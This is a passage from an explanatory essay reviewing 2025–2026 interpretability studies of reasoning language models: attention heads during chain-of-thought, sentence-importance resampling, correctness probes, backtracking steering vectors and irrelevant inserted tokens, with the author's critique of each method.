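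Some attention heads in the middle layers focused strongly on the reasoning while the model wrote its answer. Their attention moved through the reasoning in the same order as the answer, often stopping near words such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model began to check its work or try something else. These heads overlapped little with known induction heads.

One head's attention pattern also suggested the source of an error. The model had to simplify an expression whose correct form is 6r² − 4r − 24, but it left out the −24 after writing that the constant term "is 0". At that point the head attended strongly to an earlier statement that 0r³ is just 0 and can be ignored. Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the model confused the two terms. That is plausible, but the attention pattern alone doesn't establish it. Blocking the connection and checking whether the −24 returns would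 be a better test.

The researchers did intervene in a simpler task. The model had to choose whether 5 or 6 is the correct number of sides for a pentagon in one question, and for a hexagon in the other. They aligned the two pieces of reasoning and swapped block outputs at the token that stated the conclusion. In the example they show in detail, the effect reached about 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale like Zhang and Nanda's. They regard this as highly effective in flipping the answer. If the model was equally confident in both runs, an effect of 0.5 would make the two answers equally likely.

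In higher layers, swapping activations at the conclusion in the reasoning had less effect, just as swapping those next to the final answer began to have more. This suggests that attention in the middle layers copies the conclusion from the reasoning to the answer. The researchers had found the reasoning-focused heads in roughly these layers, but they didn't intervene on the heads themselves. The experiment also doesn't show that the conclusion depends on the reasoning before it, only that the answer depends on the stated conclusion.

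### Three ways to measure a sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual sentences in the reasoning matter. They used a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters and ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

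Their first method is resampling. The researchers let the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence S and 100 times from just after it. From the first group, they kept the runs in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning in place of S. They then compared the final answers:

```
importance(S) = KL( answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with S )
```

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose the model answers 19 and 20 equally often without S, but with S it answers 19 in 90 per cent of runs and 20 in the rest. The importance of S is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If S makes no difference to the answers, its importance is 0.

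Sentences that planned or expressed doubt, including those that abandoned an earlier approach, scored higher than sentences that calculated or recalled facts. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, had ranked calculations highest. Bogdan and colleagues object to that method because an earlier sentence may already have made the calculation almost inevitable.

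For example, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first got 20 by counting four binary digits for each of the five 6s. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily until sentence 13, where the model started to convert the number to decimal, and then rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point doesn't detect the rise, because the model hadn't yet calculated anything that would show the error.

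The second method looks for "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to plans, doubts and checks, and little to calculations. To test whether the heads matter, Bogdan and colleagues switched off those with the most concentrated attention and, separately, an equal number of other heads in the same layers. With no heads switched off, the model solved 64.1 per cent of the test problems.

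| Heads switched off (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The difference was statistically significant only with 512 heads switched off, over a quarter of the heads in the model. Switching off 128 heads had no significant effect in either case. This is some evidence that receiver heads matter more than other heads, but switching off so many at once could damage much more than the links between sentences.

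The third method is a form of attention knockout. The researchers blocked every head in every layer from attending to one sentence, then measured how much the predictions in each later sentence changed. In the binary problem, this linked the model's decision to recheck its answer of 20 to the later sentence stating the conflict with 19. It also linked that sentence to the model's return to the question, shortly before it explained the missing zero.

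The three methods agree only loosely. The receiver heads' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with the effects measured by resampling. For attention blocking, the correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these values substantial, because resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects while blocking aims to measure only direct ones. Still, correlations this low mean the methods often rank sentences quite differently. The researchers also acknowledge that a sentence's position affects its receiver-head score, and that blocking attention puts the model in an unusual state.

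### Predicting whether an answer is right

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split long reasoning wherever the model reached a possible answer. They then trained probes on the final block's output at the end of each part to predict whether that answer was correct.

They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for a distilled R1 model with 8 billion parameters. KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles, unlike the three mathematics datasets:

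| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

A 32-billion-parameter model reached over 0.9 on AIME. But a probe trained on GSM8K was little better than chance on logic puzzles, so these probes don't simply detect a general correctness signal.

A probe could partly predict whether a model's answer would be correct before the model had written it. On MATH, the probe was about 65 per cent accurate after the first tenth of the text leading to an answer, about 69 per cent halfway through, and 79 per cent at its best. Some of the early accuracy may reflect how hard the problem is, but difficulty can't explain the later improvement, because the problem stays the same. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would help to show how much of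 the accuracy comes from difficulty.

Stopping the model once the probe was confident enough saved up to 24 per cent of the tokens without lowering accuracy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has information about correctness but doesn't use it efficiently. The saving shows that someone with a probe can use this information. It doesn't show whether or how the model uses it, particularly as the probe reads only the final block's output. The model might use the same information in lower layers to determine whether to write "wait". The probe also doesn't identify which step went wrong.

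*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* comes closer to explaining how a model checks an answer. In the task this 2025 study used, the prompt gives the target number, so the researchers could expect attention heads to help compare a result with it. They used those heads to find other relevant weights and directions, and reported similar components in the model before its reasoning training and in the 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model.

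### Making a model backtrack

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used block outputs to control the reasoning. They collected 500 pieces of reasoning from distilled R1 models and had GPT-4o label where a model backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested an example. For each behaviour and layer, they took a difference of means, as Hong and colleagues did for reasoning and recall, but with the full dataset as the baseline. They included the token just before each labelled passage, where the model moves into the behaviour. For backtracking, the most influential direction seemed to be in layer 12 of the 8-billion-parameter model and layer 29 of the 14-billion-parameter one. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) derives a backtracking direction in a similar way.

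On 50 new tasks, adding the direction made the model backtrack more, and subtracting it made the model backtrack less. Adding or subtracting the directions for uncertainty and for testing examples likewise increased or decreased those behaviours. This is good evidence that block outputs are enough to control these behaviours. But the test measures how often a model backtracks, not whether the backtracking was justified. Like Hong and colleagues' direction, the backtracking direction is the same for every problem, so it can't encode the particular error that led the model to backtrack. To explain a particular "wait", a researcher would have to find which earlier text pushed the activations in that direction, and how attention carried that information forward.

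### Tokens with no visible content

Extra tokens can change a model's answer even when they contain no information about the question. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on simple tasks without letting them write out any reasoning. Many became more accurate when the researchers inserted a fixed sequence of irrelevant tokens before the answer, though the effect varied with the model, the task and the tokens.

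Inserted tokens can improve a model's answers even when the model can't use them to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-235B on multiplication while blocking attention from the inserted tokens to everything before them. In one setting, the improvement remained almost unchanged, although no information about the question could reach the inserted tokens. The tokens may have helped by shifting the positions of later tokens or changing how those later tokens distribute their attention. In other settings, blocking attention in different places had different effects, and no single route accounted for the whole improvement.

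On another task, probes could read the right answer more accurately from the kind of inserted tokens that helped the model more, but the model may not use this information. The gain from inserted tokens was also small compared with the gain from ordinary written reasoning.

### Sentences, attention or activations

Sentences are a useful unit to study because they often match the steps of an argument and there are far fewer of them than tokens. Resampling also doesn't change the model's internals, so it measures what happens in text the model would normally write. However, it works poorly for steps that the model almost always takes. In the pens problem, nearly every new sample would again contain "minus 8 is 28", leaving few alternatives to compare. The step could get a low or unreliable score even though the answer depends on it. A sentence also may not describe what the model computed,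 and the experiments with inserted tokens show that text can affect an answer for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

Studying attention between sentences can show where a later step got its information, which resampling can't do directly. For example, it could show that the forward pass producing the 7 attended to the 28 and not the 36. But averaging a head's attention over a whole sentence can hide the one token that mattered, and attention alone doesn't show what information the head copied.

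Only activations can show how the model divided 28 by 4, or whether it had worked out the 7 before writing the steps. But they are hard to analyze because there are so many. An average solution in the Thought Anchors study has about 202,000 block outputs (4,208 tokens × 48 layers), each a long vector, and roughly 17 billion attention weights. Even a complete explanation of each forward pass could leave out why the model chose one plan over another.

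I think sentences are the best unit for finding the decisive step in a long solution, but they aren't enough to explain it. Attention can narrow the search to the earlier text that a step uses, and activations can show what the model does with that text. For the pens problem, one could replace the block output at "28" with the output from a run that has "24" there, one layer at a time, without changing the text. The layers at which this makes the model write 6 would show how late in the network the division still depends on reading that position.
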